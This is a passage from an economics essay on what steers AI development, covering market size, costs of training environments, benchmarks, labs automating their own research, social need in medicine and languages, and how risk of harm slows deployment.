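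A potential market 1 percent larger led to about 4 percent more new drugs, not counting generic copies. That response sounds enormous, but when the potential market grew by 1 percent, actual sales seem to have grown by about 4 percent. New drugs therefore increased roughly in proportion to sales. A simplified form of Acemoglu and Linn's model shows why:

$$n = \max(\delta\pi - r,\ 0)$$

Here *n* is the number of new drugs of one type per year, *π* is the yearly profit from the best drug of that type, *δ* is the number of new drugs that a dollar of research yields on average, and *r* is the interest rate. Suppose a billion dollars of research yields one new heart drug, the best heart drug earns $300 million a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. The model predicts 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 new heart drugs a year, or one every four years. If the profit doubles, the number rises to 0.55 a year.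 If the profit is only $40 million, nobody does the research, even though the drug would be just as easy to find. This is one reason companies develop few drugs for diseases of the poor. But *δ* matters as much as *π*, so even a large market won't lead to many new drugs if the science is too hard.

Later research found weaker effects. Using newer data and methods, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* that 10 percent more expected revenue leads to only about 2.3 percent more innovation. In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research, the science that later drugs draw on, in the decade after the US government began subsidizing prescriptions for older people through Medicare Part D. Markets may therefore steer products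 more than the underlying science. Products and science are probably less separate in AI, where the companies that sell models also do much of the research.

### When a product is worth building

A developer's decision can be written as an inequality. The product is worth building if

$$p \times R > D + I + A + L$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *R* is the revenue the developer could obtain after running costs, *D* is the cost of data and training, *I* is the cost of fitting the product into customers' work, *A* is the cost of approval and *L* is the expected liability for harm.

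Suppose a company thinks it has a 50 percent chance of building software that settles billing disputes for dentists, and that success would bring in $40 million. The expected revenue is $20 million. If data costs $6 million, integration $7 million and liability $1 million, with no approval needed, the total is $14 million and the company should go ahead. Software that sets anaesthetic doses for the same dentists might have the same chance of success, bring in the same revenue, and cost the same for data and integration. But if approval costs $8 million and expected liability is $5 million, the total rises to $26 million, and the product isn't worth building unless success would bring in more than $52 million.

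*R* can be much smaller than the value of the product to its users, since competition pushes prices down and some users can't pay. *L* can also be much smaller than the harm, because it leaves out externalities.

The wage bill gives a rough idea of how large *R* could be. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports about 1.7 million US software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Its author, a writer at Epoch, expects AI companies to focus on more lucrative work than writing, such as coding and finance.

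Training may cost about the same for both. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build training environments. Several said that a training task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. The startup Mechanize estimates that a developer then spends about $2,400 on computing power to train a model on each task. The table assumes that training takes 5,000 tasks at $1,000 each and that the developer can collect 1 percent of the wage bill for a year.

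| | Software engineers | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1.7 million | 350,000 |
| Median pay | $133,000 | $70,000 |
| Approximate wage bill | $226 billion | $24.5 billion |
| Tasks and computing | $17 million | $17 million |
| 1 percent of the wage bill | $2.26 billion | $245 million |
| Revenue per dollar of training | $133 | $14 |

The inputs are rough. The figure for writers combines four Bureau of Labor Statistics occupations, including technical writers and editors, and Epoch AI describes their median pay as a ballpark. A wage bill should also use average rather than median pay. At the hourly developer pay that Dominski and colleagues list, the software total would be about $195 billion. Mechanize sells training environments, so it benefits if customers believe that a cheap task wastes expensive computing power. These problems are unlikely to reverse a ninefold difference.

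The calculation also leaves out the cost of the underlying model, the researchers' salaries, failed attempts, integration and the cost of running the product. Good writing is harder to grade than code, so 5,000 tasks might teach a model much less about it. And most people who write at work aren't professional writers, so professional writers' total wages understate the market for a writing tool.

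Even with these gaps, automating writing would probably be profitable too. A developer earning revenue equal to 1 percent of wages would recover $17 million in training costs within a year from an occupation of 34,000 people earning $50,000 each. A larger wage bill therefore explains which occupations are automated first only if developers have to choose among them because something else is scarce, such as computing power or researchers' time.

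### Buying the missing data

The market partly determines which data exists, because AI developers pay people to produce it. According to Barber and Denain, developers began with training environments for mathematics and coding. Demand for mathematics environments may now be shrinking, partly because those skills don't carry over well to other work, while demand for office-work environments is growing quickly. For example, a model might have to make a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader compares it with a correct table. One founder said that AI companies care most about what is "valuable" and "quantifiable", and that office work is perfect for both. The founder sells such environments, but the companies' spending supports the claim.

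Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in the year from September 2025. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee put the price of a good copy of Slack, the workplace messaging program, at around $300,000. Exclusive use of an environment costs four to five times as much.

Code is easy to turn into training tasks because programmers already keep records of their changes and tests. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a project called SWE-rebench that began with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. Software automatically selected the changes that came with tests and ran those tests before and after each change, which yielded 21,336 usable tasks. Demand for private code is so high that Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring failed startups just to turn their code into training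 environments.

For most other work, people have to write the tasks. Mercor, one of the largest recruiters for this work, finds doctors, lawyers and social workers for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). These experts invent tasks, write model answers and set out how to grade an attempt. Bankers do this too, and in late 2025 Mercor was paying its experts a total of more than $1.5 million a day, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

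An expert's fee depends largely on what the expert could earn elsewhere and how few others can do the work, so these rates don't show that civil rights law is a bigger target than software. Total spending on each field would be a better measure, but the contracts are mostly private. The demand for social workers shows that developers also buy data for less well-paid occupations.

Public benchmarks partly show what developers aim for, and two studies of them reach different conclusions about markets. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents to the O\*NET occupations. Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6 percent of American workers. Management accounted for only 1.4 percent of the benchmark examples, although it pays well and 88 percent of its work is digital.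 Legal work, which is 70 percent digital, accounted for 0.3 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that convenience, especially how easy a task is to state and check, matters more to benchmark designers than economic value.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by contrast, found that among tasks with similar exposure to AI, benchmarks are more likely to cover those in occupations with larger wage bills. Its 29 benchmarks cover much of the AI-exposed work done by lawyers but almost none of that done by legal secretaries and court clerks. Mercor chose benchmarks partly for their economic value and limited how many came from each field, which may have produced some of this pattern. It also sells training data and would like developers to fill the gaps. Both results can be true if developers start with work that is easy to check and, within that work, prefer larger markets. But both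 studies leave out most of the private environments that AI companies buy, which may be more concentrated in large markets.

### Why a small bakery checks its own flour

A product also has to be worth buying. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) studied this for computer vision (members of the team summarize the results in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*). They found 414 tasks in O\*NET that computer vision could take over in some way, and asked people who do these tasks how accurate a system would have to be. They then estimated the cost of a system that accurate and compared it with the wages the system would save.

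One of their examples is a bakery with five bakers, each costing $48,000 a year. Bakers spend about 6 percent of their work checking the quality of ingredients, so a machine that did all the checking would save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or $14,400 a year. In general, a firm with *N* workers who each cost *w* and spend a share *s* of their time on the task should automate it only if

$$N > \frac{F}{w \times s}$$

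where *F* is the yearly cost of the system. If a system cost $200,000 a year, a bakery would need at least 70 bakers to justify it.

By this method, firms could profitably automate tasks that account for only 23 percent of the pay for vision work. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could automate less than a tenth of its own vision work. But the share rises to as much as 88 percent if a supplier sells one system to a whole industry at competitive prices. A hundred small bakeries could share the $200,000 system for $2,000 each. A sole supplier, though, could charge each bakery nearly $14,400 and keep most of the savings. Brookings warns that high fixed costs may lead to such monopolies.

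The 23 percent estimate is probably too low for today's market. Svanberg and colleagues included the cost of customizing a vision system for each task, but many current language models can answer questions about a photograph without special training. These models may not be accurate on pictures of flour, and someone still has to install the camera and connect it to the bakery's work. The estimate also counts only saved wages. If the machine caught bad flour that bakers miss, it might pay for itself sooner.

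### Who controls the data and the customers

Fixed costs favour large firms, which helps to explain why they use AI more than small ones. This pattern does not hold among the smallest firms, probably because they buy ready-made tools instead of building their own. Software development has long been concentrated in a few firms. Between 2009 and 2018, 250 firms accounted for 85 percent of US private spending on software developed in-house, according to research by Bessen and Wang that Brookings cites.

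Established companies also own records that AI developers want, and they have reasons not to share them. A bank that shares its records with an AI company may help create a cheaper competitor. Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody told TechCrunch, in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, that AI companies get around this by hiring such firms' former employees, who know how the work is done. Foody earns money from this arrangement, but the logic is sound. A former banker can describe how to assess a loan but can't recall thousands of real loans and which borrowers repaid them. Hiring former employees is therefore better for teaching AI procedures than for replacing records of results.

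Access to customers can be just as hard to get. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its shopping site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. Kourabi and Patel point out that an agent lets shoppers avoid Amazon's advertisements. Amazon can also use access to bargain, and Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that it was negotiating with OpenAI. Google has made it harder to copy data from Gmail, while its own office programs let it see how hundreds of millions of people work. An outside shopping agent's progress depends on a few companies' permission, even though shopping is digital and the market is huge. Other companies, such as Shopify and Stripe, have cooperated with OpenAI.

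A few AI companies also influence what models learn for many industries. More than 35 startups sell training environments, but most have fewer than 20 employees and serve at most three customers. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't want an environment for court clerks, a startup that builds one may find no other buyer. Courts have little influence over this because they don't buy training environments.

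### Laboratories as their own customers

AI companies have an especially strong reason to automate their own research. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028. They also write that Anthropic expects its systems in 2027 to find breakthroughs that would otherwise take years. Google DeepMind has focused its purchases of training environments on coding and computer use, particularly tasks related to machine learning.

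Automating AI research could be worth more than the field's small wage bill suggests, because its few researchers decide how to use very expensive computers. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. If AI researchers could get 10 percent more out of that computing power, the gain would be worth about $1.9 billion a year to OpenAI, close to the $2.26 billion in the table for 1 percent of all US software engineers' pay.

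Most of the costs in the developer's inequality are also lower. The company already has the code, the records of past experiments and the expert staff. It has no outside customer to persuade, and it usually doesn't need a regulator's approval to let an agent run an experiment. Better research tools can then improve the company's products in every other field. The company would have this incentive even if nobody outside it bought an AI researcher, but the incentive doesn't make the research easier to automate.

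### Where investors put their money

Startups give another view of which work looks profitable. *Follow the money* (Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues, 2026) builds an exposure index from AI startups funded by Y Combinator, an American investor that accepts around 1 percent of applicants. It uses a language model to assess whether each startup's product matches the main tasks of each O\*NET occupation. An occupation's score depends on how many startups match it. Because each startup has had to convince investors, the index reflects a judgement about the market as well as the technology.

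General office clerks score highest on the startup index, and data scientists and market research analysts also rank high. Judges and paediatric surgeons rank low. The contrast is sharpest between occupations that other indexes rate as equally exposed. In the 2024 version of their study, Fenoaltea and colleagues found that database administrators and lawyers scored almost the same on Felten and colleagues' index. On the startup index, which runs from 0 to 1, database administrators scored about 0.8 and lawyers about 0.05.

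Lawyers are well paid but score low on the index, so a large wage bill isn't enough to attract startups. Fenoaltea and colleagues suggest that high stakes and ethical concerns put startups off. The index provides no direct test of this explanation, and a low score may also mean that startups' descriptions didn't resemble the official description of the job. The index also counts startups rather than their revenue, so ten tiny companies count for more than one that dominates its market. AI companies have since shown strong interest in legal work, judging by what they now pay lawyers to write tasks.

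Higher pay also doesn't always go with more delegation to agents. Lee and colleagues found that delegation rises with wages in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with wages in those that require a master's degree or more. They suggest that work in the second group may be hard to specify in advance, or that these professionals have enough control over their work to put off delegating it. If the second explanation is right, the people whose time is most valuable to save are also the most able to avoid using AI.

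### Why small markets may not have to wait

The argument from market size assumes that each market needs its own product. A general model weakens this assumption, because the developer pays for most of the training once and sells the model in many markets. Suppose software for court clerks has a 50 percent chance of success and could earn $3 million, for an expected revenue of $1.5 million. Spending $17 million to train a model just for this software would not make sense. But if a general model already reads and drafts documents well, a small company might need only $500,000 to adapt it and $200,000 for liability, which would make the product worth building.

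New companies seem to be taking advantage of this. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that after generative AI spread, startup formation was 20 percent higher in industries more exposed to it than in less exposed ones. A growing share of these startups offered new AI products, and many appeared in places with little venture capital. The startups were also smaller, as one would expect if serving a small market had become cheaper. But the study compares industries by their exposure to generative AI, not by their size, so it doesn't show that small markets are catching up.

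*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how small markets could catch up and why they might have to wait. In the model, using AI for a task produces data that improves AI at that task and at related ones. A company switches from people to AI once a dollar spent on computing produces more than a dollar spent on wages does. If a chain of related tasks connects every kind of work, AI eventually automates nearly all of it, including work that started with little data. But if the tasks in one group are closely linked to each other and only weakly linked to the rest, using AI in that group mostly produces data for the same group. The rest of the economy may then wait a long time, though it is eventually automated too.

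Companies also have too little reason to shorten that wait, because they ignore the benefits their data will bring to others. Farboodi and colleagues find that when an economy needs some of every kind of work, it would gain from initially using more AI on tasks with little data than companies choose to. The opposite is true when one kind of work can easily replace another. The model doesn't establish which case describes today's economy, and it treats all the data from a task as available for training, which the examples of Amazon and the banks show is unrealistic.

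A general model also does little to reduce the costs of integration, approval and liability. The company selling to court clerks still has to connect its product to each court's filing system and convince the court that the product is safe. It may also have to pay for its own tests, since few public benchmarks would show how often a general model gets a clerk's work wrong.

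## Does AI go where social need is greatest?

Cheaper general models may open up small markets, but hundreds of millions of the people who most need help from AI have little money. To find out whether AI reaches them anyway, researchers have to measure need separately from what people can pay.

### Measuring need without counting money

In health, the usual measure is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which stands for one lost year of healthy life. Researchers add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with a disease, multiplied by a weight *w* that runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death:

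$$\text{DALYs} = \text{years lost to early death} + w \times \text{years lived with the disease}$$

A person who lives for 10 years with a disease whose disability weight is 0.2, then dies 30 years early, loses 2 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) to illness and 30 to early death, for a total of 32. The total is the same for a banker in Luxembourg and a farmer in Burundi, although the farmer would add little to a sales forecast. The world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, including 157 million to stroke and 90 million to diabetes, according to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*.

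Another measure of need is how many people lack a service. Britain has about 33 doctors per 10,000 people and Tanzania has 1.3, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Could AI widen global health inequalities?* (2026). For language technology, the simplest measure is the number of speakers, though it overstates the need of those who are also fluent in English.

None of these measures shows how much AI could help. Many newborns die because a clinic has no nurse, oxygen or antibiotics, and software can't supply those. *Research priorities for data science and artificial intelligence* (2026) partly addresses this problem by having 51 experts score 155 research ideas for global health on feasibility as well as disease burden and equity. Their top priorities focused on preparing for epidemics.

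Markets also respond to need only when meeting it brings in revenue. Suppose software that detects a parasite would help two million people, who could each pay 50 cents. It costs $6 million to develop and has a 50 percent chance of working. The expected revenue is $500,000, so no company will build it for profit. If a charity promises $10 per patient, the expected revenue rises to $10 million and a company could expect to make a profit, even though the patients' need hasn't changed.

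### AI devices and the burden of disease

Medicine is a good test because every branch treats people in need, and in the United States insurers or public programmes pay for care in most branches. The FDA had authorized 1,614 AI devices by September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of them, or 76 percent, followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154 and neurology with 76.

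Cardiovascular medicine's second place fits the explanation that AI goes where need is greatest. Heart and circulatory diseases cause the world's largest disease burden, at 437 million disability-adjusted life years in 2023, according to HealthDay's *Globally CVDs were leading cause of disability adjusted life years*. That is about 16 percent of the global total.

In other specialties, the number of AI devices matches need poorly. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted only four AI devices under obstetrics and gynecology by the end of 2025, and six under microbiology. Yet disorders of newborn babies are the largest cause of lost years of life worldwide, according to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries*. No device had gone through a psychiatry panel, although mental disorders accounted for 5.4 percent of all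 DALYs in 2021, according to *Global Burden and Inequalities in Mental Disorders Across Countries and Territories*.

These counts exaggerate the mismatch, because radiology is a technique, not a disease. Software that spots strokes on head scans may count as radiology, and so may software for pregnancy ultrasounds. Golshani and Joseph also note that mental health tools may have gone through other panels.

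*Beyond the Growth* (Kwon, 2025) sorted 596 registered clinical trials of AI by disease area. Cardiovascular medicine had 10.1 percent of the trials and mental health 3.4 percent. In both areas, the share of trials was a little under two-thirds of the share of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a measure of disease burden. Gastroenterology had the most trials, with 22.8 percent, ahead of cancer with 20.1 percent. Many of the gastroenterology trials tested software that assists during a procedure, for example by marking growths on live colonoscopy video. Infectious diseases had only 1.5 percent, though some trials on lung infections may be counted under lung medicine instead.

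Part of this pattern is older than AI. *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden* compared each disease's share of all health research between 1999 and 2021 with its share of DALYs. Relative to their burden, cancer and digestive diseases received more research, while cardiovascular disease, respiratory infections, and maternal and newborn disorders received less. AI developers may have followed the money and data from earlier research. The same seems true of drugs, where about 70 percent of AI research and development between 2018 and 2022 went to cancer and neurology, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development*.

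An authorized device also may not meet a need. 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* reports that researchers had tested only three of 1,357 FDA-listed devices on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or hospital readmission.

### How radiology got ahead

Radiology's lead began with DICOM, a standard for storing and sending medical images that the field adopted in the 1980s and 1990s. It allowed scans from different manufacturers' machines to go into one archive. But digital images weren't enough by themselves. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that radiology accounted for only 15 of the 42 AI devices authorized up to 2015. Its share rose to 62 percent in 2016–2019, once neural networks had become good at recognising images, and to 86 percent in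 2020–2022.

Those networks needed labels, and radiologists had for decades written a report on every scan for the doctor who ordered it. To label the X-rays that later trained CheXNet, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health ran software over these reports to find mentions of 14 conditions. The labels contained errors, but they cost far less than paying doctors to read 100,000 images again. A psychiatrist's notes, by contrast, describe a conversation and seldom contain a finding that anyone can confirm by looking at a picture.

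Hospitals were also used to buying expensive equipment and software for scans. Scanner manufacturers could sell AI as an addition to machines their customers already owned. Of the AI devices from large, long-established manufacturers, 93 percent are for radiology, compared with 72 percent of those from startups.

The approval route then made it easier for other developers to follow. Mesko counts 1,553 devices, or 96 percent, that went through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a company shows, usually without a new clinical trial, that its device is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. Once a program that flags bleeding in the brain is on sale, the next developer can compare its own program with it. The first developer in a new specialty may have no similar device to use for comparison.

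This route can't be the main cause, because radiology also leads under other regulators. Radiology accounts for 69 percent of the 154 devices in *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025* and 61 percent of 125 listings in Australia, according to *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*. The American process may help explain why radiology's share is even higher in the United States.

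Of these causes, only the hospitals' willingness to pay depends much on need. Radiologists in many places have more scans than they can comfortably read, and faster reading could help patients. But the file format, the written reports and the approval route would have favoured radiology even if patients had needed help with depression far more.

Recent growth in other specialties also looks unrelated to changes in need. Between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025, new authorizations rose from 6 to 45 in neurology and from 4 to 19 in gastroenterology and urology, faster than disease burdens change. Lee and Youn suggest that better data, such as large collections of labelled colonoscopy video, is one plausible cause, but they didn't measure its effect.

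### Whose bodies are in the data

Medical AI is trained mostly on data from patients in a few countries. In *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (2022), Celi and colleagues examined clinical AI papers published in 2019 and found that 41 percent of the datasets came from the United States and 14 percent from China. Radiology was the most common specialty among the papers.

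The gaps can be extreme for particular groups. Wen and colleagues (2022) reviewed public collections of more than 100,000 skin cancer images in total. Only 2,436 images had a record of the patient's skin type. Of those, ten showed brown skin and one showed dark brown or black skin. Skin cancer is rarer in people with dark skin, but 11 images are hardly enough for a developer to check whether software works for them.

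Research on AI for eye disease follows a similar pattern. The International Centre for Eye Health mapped 6,362 papers and found that China and the United States had produced almost half. Many countries with high rates of blindness and few eye doctors had produced little. India is an exception, with 431 papers, the third-highest total. The researchers warn that paper counts don't measure where patients use AI or benefit from it.

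### Speakers and text

A second test compares the number of people who speak a language with the amount of text available for training. The table uses figures from Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that developers often use in pretraining.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl (%) | Share per 100 million speakers (%) |
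|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 11.5 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 4.4 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99 | 0.45 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Nepali | 32 | 0.053 | 0.17 |

The archive holds more than 60 times as much Czech per speaker as Arabic. Hindi, with roughly 600 million speakers, made up 0.20 percent of the archive in early 2025, according to *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025). Finnish, with 5.5 million speakers, makes up 0.37 percent.

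Models mostly perform better in languages with more available text. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three other models judged how much of the meaning survived. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, so text share accounts for about three-quarters of the variation. Because the relationship is logarithmic, an increase from 0.01 to 0.1 percent goes with about as much improvement as an increase from 0.1 to 1 percent, so a little new text can help a neglected language a great deal.

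Models also do much worse on grammar tests in languages with little data. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), they scored 60 to 69 percent on the languages with the least data, where guessing would score 50, and about 30 to 35 points higher on those with the most. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on the structure of 2,660 languages. The size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of text collections predicted accuracy better than the language's location or family.

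Languages with more speakers tend to get better answers, as *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) found for one of Meta's Llama models. These languages usually have more text too, so the pattern may reflect data rather than need. Korean and Tagalog, the main language of the Philippines, are a more informative comparison because each has about 80 million speakers. Burkert and colleagues put Korean in their top group because every major AI company trains and tests its models specifically for it. They put Tagalog in the bottom group because Filipinos write so much online in English. South Korea is also much richer than the Philippines. The comparison is imperfect because Filipinos who read English well can use an English chatbot, but those who can't are likely to be poorer than average.

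The gap is narrowing with successive models, so speakers of neglected languages may eventually get good models, some years after everyone else, without any company setting out to serve them.

### When governments and charities pay

Tuberculosis screening shows that social need can speed the adoption of AI. The disease kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poorer countries where radiologists are scarce. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended software as an alternative to human readers for interpreting chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over. Governments and donors such as the Global Fund help pay for the X-ray machines and software.

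Qin and colleagues (2021) tested five commercial AI products on X-rays from almost 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five did better than local radiologists. Using the software to choose which patients get a more expensive laboratory test could halve the number of those tests and still catch over 90 percent of cases.

The recommendation came about five years before Vara's certificate for mammograms, so poor countries had permission to delegate this reading to software well before rich countries delegated theirs. Without software, many clinics would have had no reading at all. Other factors still mattered, however. Developers could use the digital images and methods that radiology already had, and they could check results against a reliable laboratory test.

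In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, up to four weeks ahead. A farmer who plants during a false start to the rains can lose the seed, but few small farmers could pay for a forecast. The ministry used models from Google and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Both were trained on decades of weather records from public agencies, much as AlphaFold was trained on a public archive of protein structures.

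Public and philanthropic money can also fill gaps in language data, sometimes by accident. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) reports that Hausa, spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger, has a good deal of online text from the BBC and Voice of America, while Fongbe, from Benin, has almost none. The paper's tests extracted more usable Hausa than Fongbe from commercial models. This is consistent with the difference in online text, but OpenAI and Google don't disclose how much of each language their training data contain. The African Next Voices project set out to fill such gaps. With a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, its researchers recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages and released recordings in 2025. The same grant would pay for fewer than 1,000 of the more expensive training tasks that AI companies buy, including the computing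 needed to use them.

### Poor users as a by-product

General assistants may reach poor people without being designed for them, since a free chatbot costs little more to offer in Lagos than in London. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that by May 2025, ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. But use in the lowest-income countries started from a very low level, and several of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

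AI use differs widely between countries. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) scored 141 countries by how exposed their mix of jobs is to AI. Luxembourg scored highest at 0.37 and Burundi lowest at 0.14. A score 0.10 higher was associated with 12 times as much use of Claude per working-age person and, by Microsoft's measure, a 19-percentage-point larger share of people using generative AI. Office and other knowledge work accounts for 61 percent of jobs in the United States but 5 percent in Mozambique, where 73 percent of workers farm. Because richer countries have more office work, these figures can't show whether job mix or wealth matters more. They do suggest that AI mostly reaches people who work at desks.

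A trial in Kenya also found benefits for patients' care. Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its clinicians an assistant built on OpenAI's general model GPT-4o. It checked their notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. Korom and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. Patients didn't report clearly better recoveries, and OpenAI helped to run the study. Using the assistant also required fitting the model to the clinics' work and persuading staff to heed the warnings.

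### Need when the money is equal

American insurers and public programmes pay for mental health care as well as for scans. If need decided which patients with coverage AI served first, psychiatry should have many authorized devices by now. It doesn't, most likely because its records are harder to learn from and its results are harder to check. Cardiovascular medicine's strong position isn't evidence that need matters, because heart disease is both the world's largest health burden and an enormous market.

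With chest X-rays, by contrast, the data are similar but the payers differ. Software for lung cancer and software for tuberculosis both analyze chest images, often of the same kind. Hospitals in rich countries bought the lung cancer software, while the tuberculosis software spread where governments and donors had chosen to target tuberculosis because of the deaths it causes. Need therefore seems to influence which feasible uses public and charitable payers choose. No study has isolated any further effect of need, and there is little sign of one among commercial buyers with similar budgets.

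## Does the risk of harm slow deployment?

Hospitals, courts and airlines have money and keep most of their records on computers, yet they seldom let AI act alone. The likely reason is that their mistakes can kill people or wrongly imprison them. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case for this explanation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They predict that AI will keep spreading slowly through work where errors have serious consequences, even if models improve quickly.

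Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 ways in which organizations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most still rely on simple statistical models that are decades old, and none uses transformers, the neural networks behind today's chatbots. They think safety is a major reason, because it is harder to foresee how a complex model will behave outside tests. Their example is a tool made by the hospital software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. That input made sepsis easy to identify in old records but didn't help on the ward, where the warning has to come before the doctor acts. In hospitals the tool missed two-thirds of cases and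 overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Danger also slows AI's learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, since losing a practice game harms no one. Driverless cars improve by driving, but safety concerns limit how much a company can expand each round of testing, and the process has taken over two decades.

Even *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, which disputes the essay's wider thesis, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical work. But the sepsis tool doesn't fit that claim well, because hundreds of hospitals already had it when Wong and colleagues published an independent test in 2021. *Clinical Domain*, a guide to AI in medicine, describes such tools as standard in emergency departments. It also reports that three-quarters of US health systems had at least one AI application by 2026, up from 59 percent a year earlier. That figure includes health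 systems with only a note-taking tool, but risk clearly doesn't keep AI out of hospitals, and it is more likely to slow the delegation of work to AI than the use of AI.

### How risk adds to the cost

Risk can slow deployment through licensing, liability, insurance, professional duty and public refusal. In a Utah pilot that involves the first four, the AI company Doctronic charges patients $4 to renew a prescription that a doctor has already written. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company limited the service to 191 common drugs.

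Licensing is the first constraint, because the law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, Doctronic needed an agreement with the state that requires a physician to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If each check took a doctor five minutes at $150 an hour, 250 checks would cost about $3,100, three times what the patients pay.

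The company also carries the liability. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), it is fully responsible for running the service, can still be sued by patients, and must protect the state offices involved from any claims. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company in one of these pilots must either buy malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or set aside its own money before enrolling a patient. Such insurance may become harder to find. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and two other insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies.

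Professional duty means that someone who could lose their career must accept the risk. Every prescription in the Utah pilots carries a licensed physician's name, so the company has to find a physician who will agree to that. Other doctors may object. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board can only advise, and the state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Doctors also earn money from the visits that such software replaces, so it is hard to tell how much of their resistance comes from concern for patients.

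Finally, the public may refuse to accept the technology. In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, about six in ten US drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In February 2026 New York's governor withdrew a proposal to allow commercial driverless taxis outside New York City because the legislature didn't support it. Some opponents were more worried about drivers' jobs than about safety.

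### Hard diagnoses and mild acne

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO, announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system starts a simulated case with limited information, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results come in. It correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

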